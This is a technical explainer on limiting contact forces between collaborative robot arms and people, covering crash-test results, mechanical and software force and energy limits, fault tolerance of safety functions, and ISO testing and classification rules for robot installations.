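Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this with a robot arm and a crash-test dummy. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) summarises the test series, which began at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre. The researchers used DLR's own lightweight arm, which weighs 14 kilograms and has a torque sensor in every joint. Fitted with a one-kilogram impactor, the arm struck the dummy's head at 0.2 to 2 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 4 kilograms.

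At 2 metres per second, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. The arm detected collisions from the torque in its joints, which began to rise only when the peak was nearly over. The researchers then triggered the reaction from an acceleration sensor in the impactor, to make detection as close to instant as they could. The injury scores were still the same as with no reaction, because the motors could not remove the arm's energy quickly enough.

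The dummy's scores were still very low. Car testers rate head impacts with the Head Injury Criterion, a score based on how violently the head accelerates. The first warning level in the European car-safety rating is 650. In a simulation of the lightweight arm at 2 metres per second, the score was about 29. With the collision reaction switched off, a volunteer later let the arm hit his head at up to 1.5 metres per second and his chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second. He was not injured.

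When the head was free to move, extra robot weight raised the injury score surprisingly little. The researchers drove three KUKA industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, into a simplified copy of the dummy's head. The two heaviest had similar scores at the same speed. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, more mass adds little to the blow, and the impact is much like running into a wall at the same speed. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot scored 246, which corresponds to a 3.6 percent chance of serious injury.

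Despite the low scores, the contact forces were high enough to break bones in the face. Under cautious assumptions, Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a heavy robot could do this at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. They concluded that the Head Injury Criterion, which mainly separates life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, is the wrong measure for robots. They also argued that the 2006 robot standard, which offered a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second as one of its options, was far too strict. That argument is about preventing injury, so it is weaker now that the limits are also meant to prevent pain.

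### When the head or chest is trapped

The results are very different when the body part is clamped. The researchers simulated each robot hitting a trapped upper jaw at 2 metres per second. The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kilonewtons. In every case the robot detected the collision and braked as hard as it could. The last column of the table gives the force estimated by the spring model without braking, using the researchers' rough figure of 100,000 newtons per metre for the jaw's stiffness.

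| Robot | Weight (kg) | Effective mass (kg) | Peak force with full braking (kN) | Peak force without braking, spring model (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm | 14 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 | 67 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 | 1,870 | 23.6 | 27.3 |

All four robots would break the jaw, and braking made almost no difference for the three lighter ones. It helped a little with the largest robot, which is so heavy that it takes about a fifth of a second to reach its peak force, but by then the force is far beyond what a person could withstand without injury. Halving the lightweight arm's speed to 1 metre per second kept the force just below the fracture limit, which full braking could not do.

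The type of stop hardly mattered either. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same collision with a trapped chest. The largest robot pressed with 14.3 kilonewtons when its brakes stopped it and 15.5 kilonewtons when its motors did, and both results were at the fatal end of the injury scale. The lightweight arm compressed the chest by 14 millimetres, which scored as no injury.

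### Where a stop does help

A stop works much better against forces that build up more slowly. In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues drove the lightweight arm into a volunteer's chest at 0.7 metres per second. The arm detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds, kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons.

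The spring model helps explain why the chest results differ from the head results. A chest is heavier than a head and only a third as stiff as a face. With ISO's values for the chest and an effective mass of 4 kilograms for the arm, the force peaks after about 19 milliseconds, so the arm detects the contact just before the peak.

The results for other body parts were mixed. When the robot's arm hit a volunteer's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, none of the reactions reduced the first peak in force, but the force then fell to zero instead of rising again. When it hit a dummy's neck at 0.2 metres per second, a short impact was followed by a bending force that grew steadily as the robot's arm kept pushing, and the reaction removed most of the bending.

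Slow clamping can be dangerous even with a light arm. As the elbow straightens, the arm gains leverage and can exert a very large force, much like a person pushing with a nearly straight leg. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that without collision detection, the DLR arm could break a trapped jaw anywhere in the last 27 centimetres before full stretch. Detection reduced this to about 2 centimetres in a simplified model of a rigid arm. In a fuller simulation with flexible joints and a more sensitive threshold, it prevented the fracture altogether. The stop has time to work during slow clamping because the force rises only as fast as the arm advances.

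The robot's reaction after a collision also matters. Haddadin and colleagues compared several reactions at 0.4 metres per second, using a spring-mounted test rig that imitated a human arm. None of them reduced the first peak in contact force, which had passed within 25 milliseconds. When the robot stopped or backed away, the rig lost contact, sprang back and hit it again. When the robot went limp, there was no such rebound, but the robot moved further and took up to 400 milliseconds to release the pressure. The researchers recommended backing away first and then going limp.

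### Newer measurements

Later tests with commercial arms suggest that a fast reaction can sometimes affect even the first peak. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports 934 impacts of two collaborative arms against a device that imitates the back of a hand. In one part of the workspace, the UR10e could stay within ISO's force limit at 0.16 metres per second, although ISO's formula allows only 0.13. The paper describes the robot's response as "likely quick enough" to influence the first phase of the impact.

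This doesn't necessarily contradict the DLR results. ISO's rule gives the UR10e an effective mass of 15 kilograms, and with that mass a clamped hand reaches its peak load after 22 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the face took in the earlier example. But the rule may also overstate the mass, as it often did for the Franka arm, in which case the force would be lower than predicted even if the reaction had no effect. Peak force measurements alone can't show whether the reaction or an overstated mass explains the lower force.

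Svarny and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in 2,250 collisions, using two collaborative arms and a 255-kilogram industrial robot with a padded, touch-sensitive skin. In free impacts, the padding alone lowered the force by about 40 percent. In clamped contact, they could not separate the skin's effect from that of the collaborative arms' detection and reaction. The forces also depended on the stop setting and the direction of impact, so the researchers recommend measuring them on the actual installation.

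Padding absorbs energy from the first moment of contact, which gives it an advantage over any stop. Svarny and colleagues calculated that a 16-millimetre pad on the UR10e doubles the robot's speed limit where it could clamp a hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second.

An installer can rely on a stop to keep a moving arm away from people if the separation distance is long enough, to end sustained clamping before the force builds up, and to prevent repeated blows if the arm doesn't rebound. A stop comes too late to reduce the first force peak of a hard impact, so the arm's speed, effective mass and padding have to keep that peak within safe limits.

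## Building a limit that survives a fault

Low speed, low effective mass and padding protect a person only while they remain in effect. Padding stays on an arm whose computer has crashed, but a speed limit inside that computer may fail. An installer who wants a limit to survive a fault needs to know which parts it depends on. Some methods depend only on the metal of the arm, while others also need a spring, an electrical circuit, or a chain of sensors and software.

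### Weak motors, light links and joints that slip

Suppose a motor can produce at most 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and a gearbox multiplies this by 100. The joint can then produce at most 20 newton-metres, or 40 newtons of force half a metre along the arm. That force is below ISO's clamping limit for every part of the body, and no command can increase it.

A weak push can still build up a lot of energy. Forty newtons over 30 centimetres put 12 joules into the arm, so the motor's top speed must be low as well. A higher gear ratio lowers the top speed, but it multiplies the force by the same factor and the rotor's inertia by the factor squared. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds about 4 kilograms to the effective mass half a metre from the joint, as much as the effective mass of the DLR arm in the crash tests. A weak motor also limits how much the arm can lift,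 since 40 newtons will hold only about four kilograms, including the arm's own weight.

A slip clutch lets a designer use a stronger motor. A spring presses two discs together, and friction carries the torque from the motor to the arm. Above a set torque the discs slide, so the arm gives way without a sensor or a computer. However, the clutch also drops any load that exceeds the setting, and wear or oil on the discs can change the torque at which it slips.

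Any torque limit protects less near the joint, where the same torque produces more force. A limit of 20 newton-metres permits 40 newtons at half a metre from the joint but 200 newtons at ten centimetres, which is more than ISO allows on a clamped hand. Designers therefore also need to close or widen the gaps where a hand could get caught.

### Springs in the joints

A series elastic joint has a spring between the motor and the link, the moving section of the arm. When the link hits someone, it slows down, while the motor keeps turning and winds up the spring. The motor's push therefore reaches the person gradually, and the spring needs no power to do this.

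Joint elasticity helps less in a hard impact than one might expect. In *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2010) compared full-size robots with elastic joints to ones with conventional joints, which already had some flexibility. The added elasticity lowered neither the head-injury score nor the impact force. A softer spring does not reduce the mass of the link, which mattered more than the motors in DLR's crash tests.

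A variable-stiffness joint can be soft before a collision or soften once the robot detects one. *Novel Supernumerary Robotic Limb based on Variable Stiffness Actuators for Hemiplegic Patients* (2022) tested both options on an extra robotic arm for people paralysed on one side, and being soft beforehand worked better. The collision lasted under 60 milliseconds, whereas the change in stiffness took 450.

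Springs also create a hazard because they store energy. Suppose a brake holds a link while a motor takes one second to wind a spring with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian through 0.3 radians, storing 4.5 joules. If the link has an effective mass of 4 kilograms half a metre from the joint, that point reaches 1.5 metres per second 0.16 seconds after the brake releases. Without the spring, the motor turning at the same speed would move that point at 0.15 metres per second.

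*Optimally Controlling the Timing of Energy Transfer in Elastic Joints* (2023) describes a joint with clutches that can hold a loaded spring while the link moves separately, and release it later. It also cites evidence that an elastic arm is safer than a rigid one at the same speed. That is true, but releasing the spring can make the elastic arm move faster. To keep the spring a safety feature, a designer has to limit its travel mechanically so that a wrong command cannot load it with too much energy.

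In *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator* (2002), Zinn, Khatib and colleagues at Stanford University proposed splitting each joint's work between two motors. A large motor at the base of the arm supplies the slow, heavy effort through a spring, and a small motor at the joint supplies the quick corrections that the spring would otherwise smooth out. The large motor's heavy rotor no longer moves with the arm in an impact, and the arm keeps its precision.

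The Stanford group later claimed a tenfold reduction in effective inertia. In the spring model, that would allow about three times the speed against a trapped body part. But the large motor can still push slowly through its spring, so this design protects better against blows than against clamping.

### Current limits

The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current. If a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, capping the current at two amperes limits its torque to about 0.2 newton-metres, which makes even a strong motor as weak as the one described above.

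Whether the cap survives a fault depends on what enforces it. A power supply that cannot deliver more than two amperes enforces the cap without software. A limit set in the motor drive's software holds only while the drive's current sensor and program work, and only until somebody changes the setting.

Gravity makes the cap less exact. Suppose the joint can produce 20 newton-metres and needs 15 of them to hold the arm out straight. That leaves 5 for pushing upwards, or 10 newtons of force at half a metre. When the arm pushes downwards, its weight adds to the motor's torque, and the force reaches 70 newtons. A counterweight reduces this difference and lets the designer choose a smaller motor. A current cap also doesn't remove the energy of an arm that is already moving.

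### Stiffness scaling

Many controllers make an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. The further a person pushes the arm away, the harder it pushes back. This virtual spring stores energy equal to ½Kx², where K is its stiffness and x is the distance from the target.

Suppose K is 1,000 newtons per metre and a person blocks the arm 10 centimetres short of its target. The virtual spring holds 5 joules and the arm pushes with 100 newtons. If the limit is 1.5 joules, the controller has to lower K to 300, and the push falls to 30 newtons. Zanella and colleagues describe several controllers that work this way, some of which also count the arm's kinetic energy. Lowering K makes the arm follow its path less accurately, and the method fails if a position sensor gives a wrong value for x.

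### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running total of energy that the software keeps, not a physical store. It starts with a fixed number of joules. The software subtracts the work that the motors do on the arm, and in the usual version it adds back the energy that they absorb from the arm when they brake.

*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a controller pushes a one-kilogram mass without friction, using a steady force of one newton. The tank starts with one joule.

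| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Energy of the mass (J) | Left in the tank (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 |

The controller uses the second half of the energy budget in the last 0.4 seconds, because the same force does more work each second as the mass speeds up. Once the tank is empty, the software disconnects the controller, but the mass keeps coasting at 1.41 metres per second with the full joule of kinetic energy. The software then allows only braking commands, which return energy to the tank.

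In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) used an energy tank to apply ISO's limits to a simulated KUKA arm. The tank started with 5.0 joules and had a floor of 3.4, so the arm could use 1.6 joules while a person's chest was the nearest body part. When the shoulder became the nearest part, the floor dropped to 2.5 joules and the arm could use 2.5. At the floor, the software scaled down the controller's force and kept its direction, rather than cutting the controller off.

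The simulated arm often moved faster than the speed limits Benzi and colleagues had calculated from ISO's formula. Part of this gain comes from basing the speed and energy limits on different contact forces. Their speed limit for the chest, 0.29 metres per second, uses the clamping force of 140 newtons, whereas their energy limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to the transient force of 280 newtons. With 140 newtons for both, the energy limit would be 0.4 joules. A more convincing finding is that, late in the movement, the arm reached its energy limit while still below the permitted speed, because its posture and the motion of its other joints added energy that a speed limit doesn't account for.

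The simulation covered only the easy switch, from a strict limit to a looser one. If a hand moves in front of an arm that already carries 2.5 joules, the arm has to lose energy before it reaches the hand, and braking takes time. Benzi and colleagues leave a proof of safety during such switches to future work.

Their tank also gives little protection against slow clamping. An arm that presses slowly on a trapped hand has almost no kinetic energy, and their equations credit the tank with any energy the hand absorbs, so the tank never runs low, however hard the arm presses. The robot therefore also needs a separate force limit.

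Choosing the energy budget is difficult too. According to Zanella and colleagues, a tank with too little energy can cut the controller off before the task is finished, and one with too much no longer restrains anything. Walking is especially hard to budget for because it needs a continuous supply of energy, so something has to keep refilling the tank.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts commands more and more as the robot nears a boundary. For an energy limit, let h be the energy still allowed, so h = E_max − E. The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a·h, where a is a constant the designer chooses.

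An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, a limit of 1.6 joules and a = 2 per second has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second. So h is 1.1 joules, and the motors may add energy at up to 2.2 watts, a push of up to 4.4 newtons. At 0.85 metres per second, the permitted push is under 0.4 newtons. At the limit, the motors may only hold the speed or brake.

Such a robot can be proven never to cross the boundary, but only under certain conditions. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) points out that when obstacles move, the guarantee depends on assumptions about their speed and on whether the motors are strong enough to respond in time. A person can also push the arm over the boundary. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) found that an earlier barrier controller had no well-defined command past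 the boundary and might become dangerous there. It proposes a version that handles this case.

### Power, and why passivity is not safety

Limiting a robot's energy does not limit how quickly that energy is delivered. One joule delivered over ten seconds is a power of 0.1 watts, while one joule delivered in a hundredth of a second is 100 watts. Zanella and colleagues report that an arm can stay within its energy limit and still make sudden, hazardous movements.

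Engineers can add a "valve" that caps the flow out of the tank. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, multiply each command by a factor γ, which is the smallest of three numbers:

γ = min(1, P_max / p, E / (p Δt))

Here p is the power the command would use, P_max the power limit, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the time until the next command. Suppose a command would make the robot push with 20 newtons at 0.5 metres per second, which takes 10 watts. With a limit of 5 watts, γ is 0.5 and the push drops to 10 newtons. If only 0.02 joules remain and the next command comes after 0.01 seconds, γ is 0.2 and the push drops to 4 newtons.

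A drawback of this formula is that it also counts braking as drawing from the tank, so an empty tank sets the braking command to zero along with every other command.

Engineers originally introduced energy tanks to guarantee passivity, which people often confuse with safety. A system is passive if it can never give out more energy than it had at the start plus what it has received since. Two passive systems joined together are also passive. A passive robot therefore cannot start shaking more and more violently when it touches a passive object, even if the designer knows nothing else about the object.

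*Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) notes that this is why researchers often treat passivity as necessary for safety. Califano and colleagues call that naive, because what counts as safe depends on the task and the hazard. They are right that passivity isn't enough, since a passive system can still store enough energy to injure someone, as a drawn crossbow does, or a robot with a thousand joules in its energy tank. Passivity doesn't seem strictly necessary either, because a very weak arm that trembles against a hand may violate it without hurting anyone. It is still worth having, because instability is one way a stronger arm could injure someone.

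### Limits around learned controllers

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers cannot list every wrong command it might give, so a separate limit is attractive.

One approach is to train the network to use little energy. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) did this in simulation. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) limits the network's total energy and energy flow during training, but still recommends a separate passivity layer when the robot is in use. Trained behavior can fail in situations the training did not cover, while the layer applies to any command.

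A layer of this kind doesn't always keep power below its limit. Huang and colleagues had a real Franka arm slide a tool through a maze by touch, with the power valve and tank active. Measured power still exceeded the limit 2.3 percent of the time when the network planned whole movements and 3.1 percent when it chose each step separately. One possible reason is that the valve scales the force that the controller commands, while the researchers measured the force at the wrist. The arm succeeded in 89 percent of runs when the network planned whole movements and in 60 percent when it chose each step separately, but both versions had the tank, so the difference doesn't show whether the tank helped.

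*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) tested a limit around a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The network only proposes how stiff, damped and heavy the arm should feel. A separate program checks and corrects each proposal, and draws on an energy tank for any increase in stiffness or virtual mass.

In 1,000 trials with deliberately bad proposals, the check prevented all passivity violations, which occurred in 50.5 percent of trials without the correction. But in 192 simulated attempts to plug in a connector, the arm exceeded its force or torque limits in 4.7 percent, even though it never violated passivity. When the researchers replaced the network's proposals with random ones in another simulated test, about a fifth of the trials failed the safety criterion, although every proposal went through the same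 check. None of the 90 trials with a real arm, 30 of which used this controller, crossed the force thresholds. These results are the clearest measurements so far of how often a controller can be passive and still be unsafe.

An ordinary speed limit can also be enough. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) calculated that a factory robot with a learned controller carried at most 0.295 joules near people. The paper's limits were 0.49 joules for a hand and 1.60 joules for the torso, and the robot worked below head height. These figures are for free contact. For a trapped hand, the spring model gives a peak of about 210 newtons. That is above ISO's clamping limit of 140 newtons and acceptable only as a brief peak.

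Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, took a simpler route in June 2026. They did not use a learned controller. They modified the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a common type that acts like a spring and a damper at each joint. The spring's strength is multiplied mainly by

r = 1 / (1 + (E/β)^α),

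where E is the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy of the virtual spring, β is the energy around which the arm begins to soften and α sets how sharply it does so. If the kinetic energy gets high, for example because someone shoves the arm, a second term adds damping.

The researchers tried this on one arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot, with a limit of 0.15 joules, β = 0.13 and α = 3. The factor r is then 0.95 at 0.05 joules and 0.39 at the limit. A person pushed the arm at the shoulder while it tried to hold its position:

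| | Standard PD controller | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Peak energy | 0.17 J | below 0.15 J |
| Deflection of the joint | 0.185 rad | 0.47 rad |
| Time to return after release | 1.52 s | 4.30 s |

The adaptive arm gave way more than twice as far and took almost three times as long to return. The test was small, and a person applied the pushes by hand, so they may not have been equally strong. The standard controller also exceeded the limit by only 0.02 joules. Saqib and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model of the arm, that a hard enough push can still exceed the limit, and that a sharp part can puncture skin at low energy. The method also assumes that something else has already chosen the right limit.

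### The stop inside many force limits

The force monitor in *PaCo-VLA*'s checking program slows the arm at 15 newtons of sideways force and sets its speed to zero at 25. Commercial arms often work in a similar way. Electronics360's *What is force limiting in cobots?* (2026) describes arms that compare their expected and actual motion, treat a deviation as a possible collision, and stop or retract when the force reaches a threshold. Saqib and colleagues divide power and force limiting into methods that cap force and speed directly and methods that detect a collision and then react.

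Neither source gives the number of models that use detection. But if an arm does use it, its force limit includes a stop, which can fail at the same points as any other automatic stop. Electronics360 writes that the robot reacts "instantly", but the DLR tests showed that even a very fast reaction comes too late for the first peak of a hard impact. Such an arm therefore also needs a speed limit, and both the speed limit and the stop are safety functions.

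ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The 2011 robot standard required level d unless a risk assessment justified another. Level d allows between one and ten dangerous failures in ten million hours of operation. At that rate, a thousand arms that each run 4,000 hours a year would have between 0.4 and 4 such failures a year. Most would probably injure nobody, because a fault causes injury only if a person is in the way before it is detected.

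The 2011 standard also asked for a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. Manufacturers usually achieve this with two channels:

1. Two sensors measure the same quantity, such as the angle of a joint.
2. Two processors separately calculate the speed or force and compare it with the limit.
3. Each processor can stop the arm without the other.
4. If the two results disagree, the arm stops, even though neither processor can tell which one is wrong.

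Two channels protect well against a broken wire or a worn sensor, but poorly against a mistake that both share, such as a programming error or a limit that an installer entered incorrectly. The hourly failure rate covers random hardware faults, so manufacturers have to prevent shared mistakes through careful design, testing and control over who can change the settings.

A motor too weak to exceed the force limit has no comparable failure rate, because it doesn't depend on a limiting function that could fail. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* calls a system "passively safe" if it stays within its safe states when the controller does nothing. This describes a robot that is safe to switch off, whereas an arm with weak enough motors and a low enough top speed stays within its contact limits whatever the controller does.

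The Franka arm in the earlier example is allowed to approach a trapped face at up to 0.10 metres per second. If that speed limit failed and the arm hit the face at 1 metre per second, the force predicted by the spring model would rise from 65 newtons to about 650, close to the force that breaks an upper jaw.

### Which limits survive which faults

The table compares the methods under five faults. Its entries follow from how each method works, not from tests. "Holds" means that the method still limits what it was built to limit.

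| Method | Wrong command from a learned policy | Software error | Failed sensor | Changed settings | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, slow motor and light links | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, but a heavier tool raises the impact force | Holds unless someone alters the hardware |
| Slip clutch | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails if someone tightens the clutch | Holds unless someone alters the hardware |
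| Spring in the joint | Cushions the motor's push, but a command can load the spring | Same as for a wrong command | Still cushions, but the controller may load the spring | Same as for a wrong command | An attacker could load the spring deliberately |
| Current cap fixed in the circuit | Holds for torque, not for speed | Holds for torque | Holds for torque | Holds for torque | Holds for torque unless someone alters the circuit |
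| Two-channel limit on force or speed | Holds | Holds if the error is outside the safety software | A single detected failure stops the arm | Fails if the new limit is too high | Fails if the attacker can change the safety software or settings |
| Stiffness scaling, tank or barrier in an ordinary controller | Holds if its measurements and model are right | May fail | May fail | Fails if the new limit is too high | Fails if the attacker controls the computer |

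A wrong command from a learned policy is the easiest of these faults to contain, because almost any limit outside the network will catch it. Changed settings and attacks are harder to contain, since they can disable both the limit and the emergency stop if the two run on the same safety controller. A separate emergency stop circuit may still work, but somebody has to press the button in time.

Installers can combine the methods by setting a strict software limit within a looser physical one. The software limit can then change with the task and the nearest body part. The physical limit determines how badly the arm could hurt someone if the software failed, so the installer should calculate the contact force again using the motor's full torque and top speed.

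## Testing whether the limits hold in a real workplace

Even after calculating a speed limit and choosing how to enforce it, an installer doesn't know how hard the finished robot will hit someone. The calculation uses an estimated effective mass, treats the body as a perfect spring, and leaves out late additions such as a bracket with a sharp corner. Installers therefore drive the robot into an instrument that gives way like a body part, and measure the force and pressure.

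ISO's 2016 specification set the limits but didn't describe how to measure them. In the United States, the Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (TR R15.806, 2018) provided the missing methods. ISO (2023) followed with an international counterpart, ISO/PAS 5672, which covers professional use in industry and services.

The 2025 robot standard contains a test method based on the American report, but only as advice, in an "informative" annex. ISO also put the contact limits in an informative annex, but the annex on separation distances is binding.

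### The procedure

1. The installer lists every contact that could foreseeably happen. DGUV suggests thinking of a worker who reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch, clears a fault or grabs a falling part.
2. For each contact, the installer names the body part and decides whether the robot could trap it.
3. The robot runs its final program, with the tool and workpiece it will really use. The installer switches off any function that softens contact but is not safety-rated, because it might work during the test and fail later.
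4. The robot hits the instrument, normally three times for each contact.
5. The installer compares the force and the pressure with the limits for that body part. If either is too high, the robot fails.
6. After a failure, the installer lowers the robot's force limit and speed. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs a larger or softer surface. Then the installer measures again.
7. Any later change to the robot, its tool or its program means another test.

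The instrument is a plate on a spring, with a force sensor behind the spring and a soft pad and pressure-sensitive foil in front. DGUV specifies a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 10 for the abdomen, which also gets a thick, very soft pad. In practice, changing the spring changed the measured force only slightly, so installers who have kept the robot away from the head and neck may use the stiff hand spring for every measurement.

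Small mistakes in the set-up can make a robot's collisions seem milder than they are. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, specifies a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, because a flimsier one would bend and absorb part of the blow. The robot must also warm up for an hour before the test. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings per second, since a force peak can be over in a few milliseconds.

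A fixed instrument can also exaggerate the force, because it cannot recoil as a free hand would. In the spring model, the Franka arm from the earlier example would hit a fixed instrument about 3.2 times as hard as a free 0.6-kilogram hand. For a 40-kilogram back, the difference is only 7 percent. ISO's method therefore includes an instrument with a movable measuring unit and a way of converting readings from a fixed one. DGUV's instrument can correct its readings with data from tests on volunteers.

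### A gripper that passes on force and fails on pressure

Suppose an arm lowers metal parts into a tray, and a gripper finger could trap a worker's hand against the rim. ISO's clamping limits for the hand are 140 newtons of force and, at the spot with the lowest pressure limit, 190 newtons per square centimetre. Both limits double for the first half second. The readings below are invented for illustration, with force peaks close to what the spring model gives for an effective mass of 8 kilograms.

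| | ISO limit | Original finger, 0.20 m/s | Original finger, 0.10 m/s | Rounded, padded finger, 0.20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force in first half second (N) | 280 | 155 | 90 | 140 |
| Lasting force (N) | 140 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Peak pressure in first half second (N/cm²) | 380 | 530 | 310 | 170 |
| Lasting pressure (N/cm²) | 190 | 310 | 310 | 110 |

In the first test, both forces are well within the limits, but both pressures are too high because the finger has a narrow edge. An installer with only a force sensor would have approved the setup.

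Halving the speed brings the pressure peak within its limit but doesn't reduce the lasting pressure, which depends on how hard the motors keep pushing after the arm stops against the hand. To lower that pressure enough, the installer would have to cut the lasting force to about 55 newtons. If the gripper needs 70 newtons to press each part into its slot, the robot can no longer do the job. Rounding the edge and adding a pad solves the problem at the original speed.

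### Why the application has to pass

All three tests used the same arm, but only the last set-up passed. This is why the Robotic Industries Association warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", and why the 2025 standard requires assessing the whole application instead of the arm.

In a talk reported by Control Design, Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the work on the 2016 specification, ruled out the unguarded knife. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the arm presses with only 10 newtons, less than a sixth of ISO's strictest force limit. If two centimetres of blade touch the skin and the edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. To stay within the hand's pressure limit, the arm could push with no more than about 0.4 newtons, which is too little for almost any work.

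Nelson Shea's slides for *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update* give an earlier version of the example, in which the robot juggles "explosives or knives". The force of contact hardly matters with explosives. ISO similarly compares a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

Much of the work of judging an application falls to whoever assembles it. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out that this includes factories that buy the parts and assemble them themselves, often without realising that the standard's second part applies to them. The rule suits companies that sell robot arms, including her employer, Universal Robots, but it is hard to see an alternative, since the manufacturer cannot know what a buyer will attach.

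### The two robot classes

The 2025 standard does sort the arms themselves into two classes. Class I covers the small arms described earlier (up to 10 kilograms, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second), and Class II covers the rest. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a Class I arm must meet all three limits at its maximum capability, without help from safety functions, so a strong arm that software holds to 50 newtons belongs in Class II. The three researchers work at INAIL, Italy's workplace accident insurer, and based their analysis on the final drafts.

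In return, the safety functions of a Class I robot only have to reach performance level b, not d. Level b allows 30 to 100 dangerous failures in ten million hours, compared with one to ten for level d. A manufacturer can reach level b with a single channel and no monitoring, so the robot can be cheaper.

Class I robots may also come without an enabling device, which every Class II robot has. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* by the control-system maker KEBA, Class II robots must safely monitor their speed while someone controls them manually at reduced speed. That mode is limited to 250 millimetres per second, which a Class I robot cannot exceed anyway.

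A Class I robot can still cause pain. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 newtons over the smallest test area of 0.5 square centimetres gives 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the Mainz pain thresholds. But in the Korean study by Han and colleagues, pain began at an average of 24 newtons on the most sensitive body part.

The 50-newton ceiling also seems to cover only a steady push. Ferraro and colleagues read it as a clamping force, although the drafts did not define the term clearly. Under ISO's rule, a 10-kilogram arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. At 250 millimetres per second, the spring model gives a peak force of about 105 newtons on a face that is free to move and 150 newtons on one that is trapped. ISO allows 65 newtons in both cases, so an installer still has to keep such a robot away from faces or slow it down.

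The eased reliability requirement can also cause problems for the installer later. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the second part of the standard requires level d by default for an application's protective stop. Ferraro and colleagues show that a stop that depends on a level b function in the robot and a level c function in the gripper normally reaches only level b. The installer then has to add an external safety function or buy a robot with better controls than its class requires.

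### Different readings of the same text

An installer has to know which limit applies before judging a measurement, and the 2016 specification was unclear about this. One passage classifies contact only by whether the body part can recoil, while a later passage also includes how long the contact lasts. Suppose a robot arm traps a hand against a table, detects the contact and backs away after a tenth of a second. The hand could not recoil, but the contact was brief, so the contact fits neither definition in the later passage.

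Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, compared the possible readings of the ISO specification for four commercial arms. If an installer counts the contact as transient and uses the hand's mass in ISO's formula, a UR10e may move at up to 1.25 metres per second. If the installer treats the trapped hand as immovable, the limit is 0.28 metres per second. With the paper's stated inputs, the formula gives slightly higher speeds, 1.36 and 0.31, but the gap is just as wide. An installer who measures the force instead must still choose between a 140-newton limit and a 280-newton limit.

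Even the cautious version of the formula allowed speeds that were too high. The researchers ran each arm into an instrument at its lower speed, between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second, and measured the force at two distances from the robot's base. At the nearer position, all four arms exceeded 280 newtons, reaching 289 to 427. They did not test the higher speeds because they expected more than 500 newtons, the most the instrument could take. The spring model predicts about 1,100 newtons for the UR10e at its higher speed.

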